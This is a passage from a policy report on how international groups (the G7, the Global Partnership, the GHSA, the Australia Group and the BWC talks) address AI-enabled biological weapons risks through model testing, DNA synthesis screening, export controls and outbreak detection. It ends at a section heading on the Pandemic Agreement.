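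Participants also worried that small start-ups and many governments in poorer countries were missing from the discussion. The largest AI companies have staff who work on misuse, but a start-up may not realise that its product could help someone make a weapon. Participants thought hackathons, open events at which programmers compete to break a tool, were a bad way to test AI models for weapons risks, because a contestant who gets dangerous advice out of a model then has that advice. They wanted more controlled testing.

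### Existing projects that use AI for defence

The workshop's best example of AI in use against biological threats was INTERPOL's BioTracker, which uses machine learning to find patterns in large amounts of data and give early warning of a threat. Wilton Park gives no figures on how many real threats BioTracker has found or how many false alarms police have had to check, so its value is hard to judge. Vestergaard describes a commercial equivalent, BlueDot, which combines AI with human experts to track outbreaks worldwide.

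Tools like these could help shorten delays like the one that let Ebola spread in the DRC in 2026 before anyone confirmed the outbreak. But software can only analyse data that somebody has recorded, and a clinic with no tests, or no way to send samples to a laboratory, may have none. AI surveillance therefore depends on the ordinary laboratory and training projects that donors have been cutting.

Some members are also looking at how AI could support the BWC. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, held a closed two-day workshop on this for officials, companies and academics, as part of a project funded by Britain's foreign ministry.

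### What the workshop recommended and what members adopted

The recommendations covered a great deal. Wilton Park suggested that the Partnership should:

- map the companies, universities and charities whose work matters, and teach young engineers about the risks;
- scan for new technology regularly and agree on a common way to assess the risks;
- run exercises based on questions such as how weapons might spread in five to ten years;
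- adopt simple principles on responsible technology;
- send open letters to treaty bodies asking how they intend to deal with new technology;
- describe problems for companies to solve, as NATO does through its DIANA programme for start-ups.

There were also proposals for drones, vaccines and better ways to trace an attack. The idea most relevant to AI developers, mentioned only briefly, was that members might support "evaluating, training and monitoring AI models" so that people use them safely where dangerous materials are concerned. None of this was official policy, since Wilton Park's reports are the rapporteur's own account of a meeting.

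By the end of the year members had adopted some of it. In its closing message for the Global Partnership, Canada announced a strategy and action plan on what members call WMD-relevant technologies, which include AI, 3D printing, drones and gene editing. In November members also agreed on deliverables for the sub-group on problems that affect all types of weapons. According to the Global Partnership's *CBRN Security*, these deliverables cover technology, export controls and disinformation.

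Members also updated the Global Partnership's founding *Principles & Guidelines*. The new seventh principle commits them to identify and reduce threats from "emerging disruptive technologies and disinformation", and to use new tools such as AI in their own work. Officials can cite it when they seek money for AI projects. But the Partnership's public descriptions of the strategy, the deliverables and the principle contain no budget or deadline for work on AI, and no requests or requirements for the companies that develop it.

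The Partnership does not seem to have acted on some of the recommendations. It does not appear to have published any open letters or a common method for assessing risks, and its public plans do not include testing AI models.

Part of the difficulty is that the subject is so broad. The workshop considered how AI, synthetic biology, quantum technology and 3D printing might each affect chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These sixteen combinations are not equally important. Vestergaard, for instance, considered the risk from 3D printing generally low for chemical and biological weapons. A broad subject helps 31 members agree, because each government can find something in it of interest, but it also allows them to spend very little time on AI and biology.

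### The IMPACT WMD pilot

The main practical result so far is IMPACT WMD, an 18-month pilot that was due to start in spring 2026 and so should finish in autumn 2027. It brings Global Partnership members together with technologists, companies and international organisations. The partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation & Countering Threats of WMD* sets out three streams of work.

The first is a shared vocabulary. Vestergaard had found that the lack of one was making it harder to agree on standards for AI. An AI engineer may use "safety" to mean that a model refuses harmful requests, while a laboratory manager uses it to mean that nobody gets infected, so the two could easily think they had agreed when they hadn't.

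In the second stream, members scan for new developments and use scenarios to decide which risks and opportunities matter most. If they do this well, they could narrow down the sixteen combinations. But they will need to repeat the exercise often, as what happened to the 2025 estimate about AI agents shows.

The third stream uses sprints, a method borrowed from software companies. A sprint is a short, fixed period in which a small team works on one problem, usually starting from a "user story", a brief description of what somebody needs. In a hypothetical user story, a veterinary officer in Kenya has fifty reports of dead birds and needs to know which to investigate first. The team would look at the available technology and sketch a pilot project. Even a successful sprint produces only a proposal, which a member would still have to fund and somebody would have to carry out.

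IMPACT WMD has published little. Its web page has a description of the pilot and a report called *Joining Forces*, but lists no completed sprint, scenario exercise or project. In late November 2026, the Global Partnership's news page had nothing from IMPACT WMD either. Members may well have done more in private, since detailed scenarios about biological attacks should not be published, and the pilot had been running for only about eight months. But a shared vocabulary would be harmless to publish, and companies that might want to join could use it.

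If the pilot keeps to its schedule, it will end about two years and eight months after Termorshuizen's speech. France noted in its opening statement to the Global Partnership that new technologies were changing the risks, but none of its objectives for the year mentioned them. The presidency will pass to the United States in January 2027, before the pilot ends, and Chatham House had warned that work tends to lose continuity when the presidency changes. The technology sub-group has some protection against this, because Britain and France chair it together and Vestergaard, who wrote the background paper, serves as "friend of the chair". Vestergaard can therefore help see the work through, although it would also be useful to include somebody who disagreed with the paper.

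### The GHSA's statement on AI

The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA) addressed AI earlier, in June 2024, when its biosafety and biosecurity group, Prevent-3, issued the *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* in the age of AI. Members warned that AI and other new technologies could combine with synthetic biology to cause significant harm, and listed five things they would support.

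Most of these initiatives came from others. Members endorsed the WHO's guidance on responsible life science, which Canada's threat reduction programme had helped fund, and praised its separate guidance on large AI models in health care. They supported the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for scientists' conduct, and praised the declaration governments made at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. They also again asked countries to write standard rules on who may order synthetic DNA.

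Prevent-3 adopted six recommendations on AI from an NTI report. These included building safeguards into AI models "at scale", finding faster ways for governments to regulate AI in biology, and tightening checks at the point where a digital design becomes a physical organism. Members addressed the recommendations to governments, industry, scientists and civil society, but did not say which of these groups should do what, or by when.

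The statement is not binding. It uses the verbs "support", "commend" and "encourage", and it did not require any GHSA member to make a commitment or report on progress. The GHSA's own figures would not show progress on AI either, because its scores for biosafety and biosecurity cover only laboratories. A country could pass a strict law on AI design tools without moving any closer to the GHSA's target.

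In the one passage with some commercial force behind it, Prevent-3 encouraged DNA suppliers around the world to follow American screening rules so that they could keep selling to researchers with US government funding. That pressure came from American purchasing and relied on an executive order by President Biden, so this part of the group's advice depended on the next US election. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

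One other recommendation, for an international forum on AI and biology, was carried out in 2024, when NTI set up the AIxBio Global Forum. Prevent-3 deserves little credit for this, since NTI was already promoting the idea and NTI staff had coordinated Prevent-3's work the year before. Nothing else seems to have followed from the statement. It may still have been useful to officials in the group's member countries, who mostly deal with laboratories and might not have seen this guidance elsewhere.

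### The G7's own commitments

In October 2023, the G7 governments made their most direct request to AI developers in a voluntary code of conduct, published under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that spring. They asked organisations that build advanced AI to look for serious risks before and after releasing a model. One risk listed in the code is that AI could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, including for people outside governments.

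Since February 2025 the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting scheme for the code. Developers answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare. The scheme probably adds the most information about companies that, unlike Anthropic, publish little else. But companies can decline to take part, and those that admit to weak safeguards risk only embarrassment.

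G7 leaders later gave more attention to the economic benefits of AI. At their Kananaskis summit on 17 June 2025, two weeks after the Wilton Park workshop, they issued a statement that concentrated on growth, public services and wider use of AI, according to CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity*. Their arms control officials made the connection with weapons. In August the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025) named AI and biotechnology among the technologies that create security threats, and promised to reduce the risks, partly through Global Partnership projects. The directors also promised expert work on biosafety and biosecurity "in high-priority areas", but did not specify which areas.

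AI had become much more urgent by the time G7 leaders met in Évian in June 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its most advanced models, on national security grounds. *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026) describes how allied governments realised that the United States could cut them off at very short notice. Leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, regain access. It was meant to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

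The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined the leaders for lunch on the last day (Arab News, *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding came of it.

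The G7 leaders adopted nine joint statements, none of them devoted to AI. In the statement on economic growth, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss how frontier models might affect banks, productivity and jobs, and asked cybersecurity experts to share more information. That statement does not mention biology. The statement on children's safety online covers chatbots. In another statement, on the Ebola outbreak, the leaders committed more than €1 billion in emergency aid and called for a vaccine. They discussed a biological emergency and frontier AI models within three days, but Macron did not connect the two when he presented the results in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

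Macron announced a plan for democracies to set common standards for frontier models and to share what they learn about the models' effects on cybersecurity "and security more broadly", which could include biology. Ministers were to complete the plan in September. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about creating an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

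In October, G7 finance ministers decided to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, focused on the financial system, but had not announced a date (EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026)). Digital ministers met online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. The chair's statement on frontier AI afterwards raised the option of a high-level expert group, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. If governments create that group or Solomon's organisation, it could take on biological risk, but they would first have to agree on its purpose.

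### What a developer has to do

The table sorts these measures by what they do.

| Measure | Function | What it asks of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and reporting scheme, 2023 and 2025 | Voluntary standard | To assess risks, including biological ones, and report on its methods if it chooses |
| Prevent-3 statement, 2024 | Awareness | To help build safeguards, with no specific task |
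| Canada's EDGE grant, 2025 | Funding for study | Nothing |
| Non-proliferation directors' statement, 2025 | Awareness | Nothing directly |
| Partnership's seventh principle and technology strategy, 2025 | Standard for members' own work | Nothing |
| BioTracker | A working tool for police | Nothing |
| IMPACT WMD, 2026–27 | Study | To take part in discussions and sprints, if it wishes |
| Evian growth statement and the finance exercises, 2026 | Study | Nothing directly |

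None of the measures in the table is binding, so none changes what a developer must do before releasing a model. The only order that bound a developer in this period was Trump's instruction to Anthropic. It came from a single government, and the other G7 members spent part of their summit trying to get around it.

There is a reasonable case for studying the problem before writing rules. The best trial of AI use by beginners found a small and uncertain effect, and a rule written for the models of 2023 might have made little sense by 2026. The Partnership is also better suited to funding projects than to regulating companies. It could help with AI safety without any power over developers, for instance by paying specialists to test the products of small firms that can't afford testing.

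But the evidence has changed while the study has been going on. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons. It applied stricter protections voluntarily, and nothing that the G7, the GHSA or the Partnership has adopted would oblige a competitor with a similar model to do the same. Two of the three chief executives at the Evian lunch had gone there to ask for rules, so the companies were not united against them.

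## Which safeguards against AI-enabled misuse can a group of states introduce?

Restricting the release of AI models is only one way to prevent misuse. Anyone making a biological weapon with AI's help would also need materials and somewhere to work, and would have to go unnoticed until they finished. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers AI models, biological data, design tools, DNA synthesis, laboratories and outbreak detection. Governments could act at any of these points, but would need different partners at each.

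| Where misuse could be stopped | Who controls it | Where they are | Which states a rule would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to capable AI models | The developers | Mostly the United States and China | The United States for most closed models, and China for the best open ones |
| Sensitive biological data | Research funders, scientists and databases | Wherever this research takes place | The main research funders, and only for new data |
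| Purchase of synthetic DNA and equipment | More than 700 DNA suppliers, plus makers of laboratory machines | Worldwide, with large suppliers in the United States and China | At least the United States, the EU and China |
| Laboratory oversight | National regulators, funders and research institutions | Every country | Each country, for its own laboratories |
| Early detection of an outbreak | Hospitals and health and veterinary agencies | Every country | No minimum, though an outbreak can start in a country that has not joined |

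### Access to capable models

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can check who is using it, refuse requests and cut off users. A few American companies make most of the strongest closed models, so the United States could regulate them without partners. So far it has relied mainly on their cooperation. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the US government's 2025 plan put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in charge of testing advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, so developers can decline.

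Biological design tools are harder to keep track of because many come from universities. But Hopkins thought very few posed risks comparable to those of the most advanced general models. Evo 2, the largest such tool at the time, was smaller than those models, though she warned that training on biological data could still give such a tool more worrying abilities. If she is right, governments could start with a short list of tools and leave most academic software alone.

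### The network of government AI institutes

Several other governments have bodies like CAISI. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

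The new name, which drops the word "safety", describes the work fairly well. At the San Diego meeting where they agreed on it, members discussed how to run automated tests of AI models. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2026)), reports that members reached a preliminary consensus that reflected much of what CAISI was already doing. NIST adds that CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". In 2026 members met again in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, to discuss the science of evaluation with companies and civil society groups, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI (2026)).

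The network does not appear to have announced a joint test of what models can do in biology. Some members do this work themselves, such as the British institute, which covers biology in its annual report on trends in advanced AI. A joint test would let governments compare results and let members with few biologists draw on the others' expertise. But the most informative test questions are also the most sensitive, so ten members would have to trust one another with them. They would also still need developers to give them access to their models.

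Agreeing on how to measure models is useful preparation, since testing methods still differ. But China is not a member of the network of governments. NTI's new working group on testing methods includes Chinese testers, though it has much less authority than the network.

### When anyone can download the model

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterward. The best of these models are now Chinese, which makes them the hardest case for any coalition of Western states. Those states can regulate their own companies but have no authority over what a company in China publishes. They could block a download site at home, but copies would remain available elsewhere.

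Suppose Western governments require identity checks for anyone who wants advanced help with biology from a closed model, and six months later a Chinese company publishes an equally capable open model. The rule would have limited access for those six months. After that, it would mostly affect people who could not or did not want to run a large model themselves. That group might include many beginners, so the rule would still have some value, but it would do little to stop a well-funded laboratory or a state.

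Western governments may not want fewer open models. The 2025 American plan encourages open-source and open-weight AI. An open model lets a hospital keep patient records on its own computers and lets researchers study how the model works. A foreign government also cannot switch it off, which mattered more to American allies after President Trump's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

A coalition could require its own developers to test a model for biological risks before publishing the weights. If the rule were too strict, users might switch to Chinese models, and the coalition would lose influence over how developers build open models. The American plan also requires CAISI to assess the abilities of rival countries' AI systems. Members of the institutes' network could test each major Chinese release and warn one another about what it could do. Health agencies and DNA suppliers would then know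 what they might have to deal with, although the model would still be available. An agreement with Beijing on testing before release would be more effective than any of these measures.

Without one, Western states have to rely more on safeguards that work whichever model somebody has used.

### Sensitive biological data

Controls on data can affect foreign models because developers everywhere train on what scientists publish. If a research funder requires an identity check for access to new data on how viruses spread, a developer in another country cannot download it without passing that check.

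Hopkins recommends several levels of access, from data that anyone can use to data reserved for accredited researchers. The United States could make these limits a condition of federal grants and of access to government-funded computers. Scientists already accept similar limits from GISAID, an international database of influenza viruses that checks its users. Britain has published security guidance for major holders of genomic data and plans to review whether to make it law.

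A fairly small group of governments pays for much of this research, so they could introduce common rules without waiting for everyone else. They could not do much about existing data, as participants in NTI's Munich exercise objected. Hopkins also notes a US commission's complaint that China uses other countries' public data while closing off its own. Western restrictions would end the open release of new data, but they could also slow down an honest scientist who needs it during an outbreak in a poor country, which may have supplied the samples.

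### How companies check DNA orders

A digital genetic sequence cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it into physical DNA or RNA. Many laboratories order their DNA and RNA from specialist companies, which can check each order before delivering it.

When a customer orders synthetic DNA, the company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee considers whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a vaccine laboratory might. The company can then fill the order, ask for more information, or refuse and report it. Some laboratories now make DNA on benchtop machines, so newer rules cover those machines too.

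Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before any government required it. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which set common methods for checking orders and keeping records. One aim was to prevent customers rejected by one company from buying from a less careful one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke Biotech take part, although China has no national guidance on screening. This is a rare case of Chinese and Western companies accepting the same biosecurity standard without an agreement between their governments. But members vouch for their own compliance, and a supplier outside the consortium can save money by not screening.

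ISO published the standard ISO 20688-2 in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening DNA orders. It covers gene fragments, whole genes and genomes. It is voluntary, as is the more detailed standard that ISO is now considering.

### American, European and British rules

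In 2024 the Biden administration required researchers with US federal funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump ordered a replacement policy in May 2025, due within 90 days. The White House issued it 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The Biden rules would have extended screening to much shorter pieces of DNA from 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy also covers these pieces, but the change of rules, which was a domestic decision and not the result of any foreign government's actions, has delayed that protection by about a year.

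The new policy is much stronger than the old one. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers largely certified themselves. Now NIST will set standards for screening systems and test them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years and report flagged orders to the authorities. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

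The main gap in the new U.S. DNA screening policy is that it covers only federal grantees, so private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. Major American suppliers have backed legislation for the whole market, partly because careful companies now have to compete with ones that skip the checks. In June, scientists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

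Outside experts cautiously welcomed the new policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of *Science* magazine's coverage, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He is less sure that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules cover only newly sold machines. Manufacturers can offer to buy back or replace older ones but do not have to.

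| | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, with full effect in October 2027 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, and their suppliers | Loss of funding and legal penalties |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states, and fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |
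| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Suppliers and users, if they choose to follow it | None |

The EU proposal would cover more of the private market than the American policy does, but it has not been adopted. Under British guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The British government has surveyed how many suppliers follow the guidance. In July 2026 the Starmer government, which has since left office, promised to decide within a year whether to make screening a legal duty.

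### How far can one country's rule reach?

No binding global standard requires all suppliers to run the same checks, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. Zakaria and colleagues report that public information shows screening at only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they bought from, largely because few of those countries had clear rules.

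The figure of 69 probably understates how much screening DNA companies do. Some may screen without saying so, and a few large suppliers may handle far more orders than hundreds of small ones. Counting companies is still useful, because someone who wants to avoid checks might need only one small supplier that has none. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The second target matters because a company can buy screening software and then use it badly.

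American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins put the United States' share of world purchases at 30 to 40 per cent and think its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. The estimate of half depends on foreign suppliers checking every customer once they have a system for checking Americans. Many might, because it would be simpler, but the November policy doesn't require it. The policy also covers only federally funded buyers, so for now it may reach well under half of orders.

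Informal contacts may have helped to spread the idea of mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins credit networks of officials with persuading New Zealand to propose it despite the country's small market. If they are right, this is a modest success for informal cooperation. Officials can copy a good rule from abroad quickly, but their parliament still has to pass it, and New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over its other provisions, on genetically modified organisms.

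Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI-designed sequences could soon make list-based screening rules out of date. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against such sequences as well. A coalition could share the test results without agreeing on a single law, which would be particularly useful to countries without their own testing laboratory.

### The Australia Group

Some members of a coalition already coordinate their controls on laboratory equipment and pathogens through the Australia Group. The group began in 1985, after a UN investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war found that materials and equipment had come from Western states. It had 15 founding countries and added biological weapons to its work in 1991 (Brockmann, 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). Its members now include 42 countries and the EU. Australia always chairs it and provides a small secretariat.

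Members keep five common lists of items whose export they control. Two cover chemicals and chemical equipment, two cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, and one covers biological equipment and related technology and software. When a member proposes a change, technical experts may first discuss it at a meeting on new technologies. Licensing and policy officials then decide by consensus, usually without referring it to the annual plenary.

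Members have also changed the lists between meetings through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if no member objects before a deadline. Any government can still block a change, but one with no strong opinion does not have to respond. This is probably faster than asking more than forty delegations to speak in favour.

The lists take effect through national law. If members added a new kind of fermenter, for example, a Japanese company would need a licence to sell one abroad once Japan had updated its rules. Officials would consider who was buying it and whether it might end up in a weapons programme. If they refused the licence, they would tell the other members, which have a policy of not undercutting one another's refusals. Governments can also use "catch-all" controls to block exports of unlisted items that they suspect are meant for a weapon. Some countries outside the group,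 including Singapore, have adopted the lists too.

The Australia Group has discussed AI since at least June 2024, when members also talked about DNA synthesis and automation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). Britain has since given members a paper on AI risks. At the June 2026 plenary, members updated their lists and discussed AI, but the chair's statement reports only that they noted "both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2026). There is no public sign that they have agreed to control AI models.

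Brockmann gives some good reasons for waiting. Export officials need a technical description that separates a dangerous item from a harmless one, and that is hard to write while a technology is changing. Governments also worry about losing business and may disagree about the risk. But critics point out that members meet only once or twice a year, need consensus and lack strong high-level political support. There has been no major reform for ten years. Even so, Brockmann considers the Australia Group the export control regime that most reliably agrees on changes to its lists.

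Export controls suit a fermenter or a DNA synthesis machine because it has a manufacturer, a buyer and a delivery address. A language model could run on a company's computers in California while its user is in another country. In principle, a government could use a catch-all control to stop a developer from serving a suspected weapons programme, without first deciding which models are dangerous. An open-weight model would be much harder to control, since export rules generally exempt information that is already public. Export controls also don't cover sales within a country.

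Britain intends to seek more controls on toxins, equipment and technologies through the Australia Group over the next year, but its published plan does not mention listing AI models. It has also set up a G7 working group on biological weapons, which will look at advances in technology. The seven G7 governments may find it easier to agree than the Australia Group's 43 participants, and several G7 members could then take the same proposal to the larger group.

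### Oversight inside the laboratory

Laboratory inspectors can find dangerous work whether the idea came from an AI model or a textbook, but each government inspects only the laboratories in its own country. A coalition can agree on standards and help other countries meet them, as the GHSA and the Global Partnership try to do, but it cannot send inspectors into a country that has not invited them.

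Research funders can act faster than legislatures by attaching conditions to grants. Britain's main public research funder has updated its statement on research that others might misuse, with examples and an explanation of what it expects from the people it funds. Under the new American screening policy, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to check what their staff buy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that this will mean a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

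Grant conditions do not bind laboratories that never apply for grants. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, whose discovery by federal agents led to calls for tighter biosecurity rules. Automated "cloud laboratories", where customers can order experiments remotely, also need oversight. The country hosting such a laboratory could require the operator to check its customers, wherever they live. If the main host countries did this together, operators would have less reason to move to avoid the rules.

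### Early detection

If every other safeguard fails, doctors and vets may still notice an outbreak early enough to limit it. Ordinary tests look for particular germs, so they can miss one that nobody expected. Metagenomic testing reads the genetic material of many microbes in a sample at once, which makes it better suited to detecting an unfamiliar or engineered pathogen.

Eighteen British hospital sites are now setting up this kind of testing for severe lung infections. It gives a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. A separate programme feeds results from eight large hospital sites into a national system. Last winter the programme received about 900 samples and detected a suspected cause of disease in more than 90 per cent of them. The British government also tests wastewater at 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens and has run a computer-based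 exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

These are the government's own figures, and most of the patients presumably had ordinary infections. The figures do not show how quickly the system would recognise the first few cases of a new disease. The system also covers only people who reach a participating hospital.

Detection is the easiest of these safeguards for a voluntary group to expand, because countries can share early warnings without agreeing on AI policy, and each one that improves its own testing benefits even if its neighbours do nothing. Its main weakness is the cost of upkeep, especially while donors are cutting aid.

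## Are small groups faster than treaties?

A rule on DNA orders stops nobody until governments agree on it, suppliers start to apply it, and enough suppliers apply it that a customer refused by one company can't easily buy from another. The usual argument for small groups is about how long governments take to agree, but the other two steps can take much longer.

The table compares all three. It includes two legal agreements that governments reached quickly, because comparing successful small groups with only the slowest treaties would guarantee that the small groups looked faster.

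| | Time to agree | Time to put into practice | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | A little over a year, from UN findings on chemical weapons in March 1984 to a first meeting in June 1985 | Each member changes its own export rules; biological controls followed in 1991 | 15 countries at first, now 42 and the EU |
| Global Partnership | Under a year, from late 2001 to June 2002 | Three or four years for some members to set up programmes | 31 members |
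| GHSA | 20 months, from a missed health deadline in June 2012 to the launch in February 2014 | 58 countries at its target score by 2023, against a goal of more than 100 by 2024 | About 70 countries |
| Global Partnership's work on AI | Under a year, from early 2025 to the end of that year | An 18-month pilot, due to finish in autumn 2027 | 31 members, but no AI developers |
| BWC mechanisms for science and cooperation | Four years so far, from December 2022 | 2027 at the earliest | Close to 190 states, if they agree |
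| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Three years and five months, from December 2021 to May 2025, without its annex on sharing pathogens | After members adopt the annex, now due in May 2027, and 60 countries ratify | Countries that ratify; the United States has refused |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Seven months, from September 2003 to April 2004 | Binding at once, but national laws took years | Every UN member |
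| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | Five months, from April to September 1986 | In force a month later | More than 100 countries |

All the informal groups reached agreement within two years, faster than either recent set of treaty talks. But their members mostly agreed to do less. The founders of the Global Partnership promised money that each could spend as it chose, and the Partnership's AI strategy sets no rules for developers. In the treaty talks, by contrast, BWC members are trying to create lasting bodies with their own funding, and WHO members are arguing over who must share a virus and who gets the vaccine.

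The starting dates also involve some judgement. The table dates the Partnership from an American proposal, the GHSA from a missed deadline, and the BWC from a formal decision that followed decades of argument. It can't include groupings that officials discussed but never formed, because they have no founding date, whereas failed treaty talks leave a long public record.

### Four years of talks on the BWC

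BWC members set up the current talks at their five-yearly review conference in December 2022. They agreed on a final document only by removing much of its substance and leaving the main decisions to a new working group. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on BWC meetings, called this "consensus by deletion" and "consensus by deferral" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). Members decided only "to develop with a view to establishing" the two mechanisms, not to create them. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats that wording.

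One mechanism would review new science and advise members on it. The other would help countries find equipment, training and other support for peaceful biology. Some delegates insist that the two have equal prominence, so negotiators have kept the texts closely matched, and problems with one tend to delay the other. The working group must also cover verification, national laws, transparency, help after an attack, and the treaty's finances.

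The conference had encouraged the working group to finish by the end of 2025. When the group's December session closed, members had agreed on about half the draft and had only just reached page 21 of 29, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of all BWC members followed and was meant to last three days. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that governments could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and ended the meeting on the first day. Russia had been objecting since 2022 to the way observers take part.

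By August 2026 the working group had spent 50 working days on the substance. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, then said that 90.6 per cent of the text was agreed. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and if members reject the whole document, none of them has to stand by the parts. On the opening day, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer ended the session early and told everybody to "think about if they want to be serious".

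Some of the lost time was nobody's policy. Delegates had to work out whether "biannually", in a text from 2011, meant twice a year or every two years. But the main disputes are about real interests:

- **Transfers.** Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales of sensitive equipment and materials. Importing countries complain that refusals deny them technology for peaceful use.
- **Money.** The United States objected to letting donors outside the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute itself if the EU could not.
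- **Consensus.** Some delegations want the new bodies to work by consensus too.

The last of these is important for AI because, if every government's expert had to approve every sentence, a single expert could block a warning about a new kind of model. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a possible compromise, in which the experts would report their disagreements and members would read both views. Governments also disagreed about who could set up a temporary group on an urgent subject. If only the review conference could do so, experts might wait up to five years to begin studying a development in AI. Under another proposal, the mechanism's chair could suggest a group, which would be formed unless a member objected, much as the Australia Group changes some of its lists.

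Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the main objectors in recent sessions. The United States, which is due to lead the Global Partnership in 2027, has also slowed the treaty talks. In August it was the only country to reject a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of the experts, and it tried to remove a reference to the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which China wanted to keep.

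In August, members made progress on how often the science mechanism would report, including annual reports to governments, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They made much less progress on transfers. When the last session opened on 7 December 2026, they still had no agreed report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged them that week to reach consensus.

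If members agree on the recommendations by 11 December, when the session is due to end, the 2027 review conference can adopt them. Meyer has warned that the wording would still matter. The conference could put the decisions into effect immediately or start another process that produces nothing until the following conference, in 2032. That would be ten years after members first agreed to work on the mechanisms.

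### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

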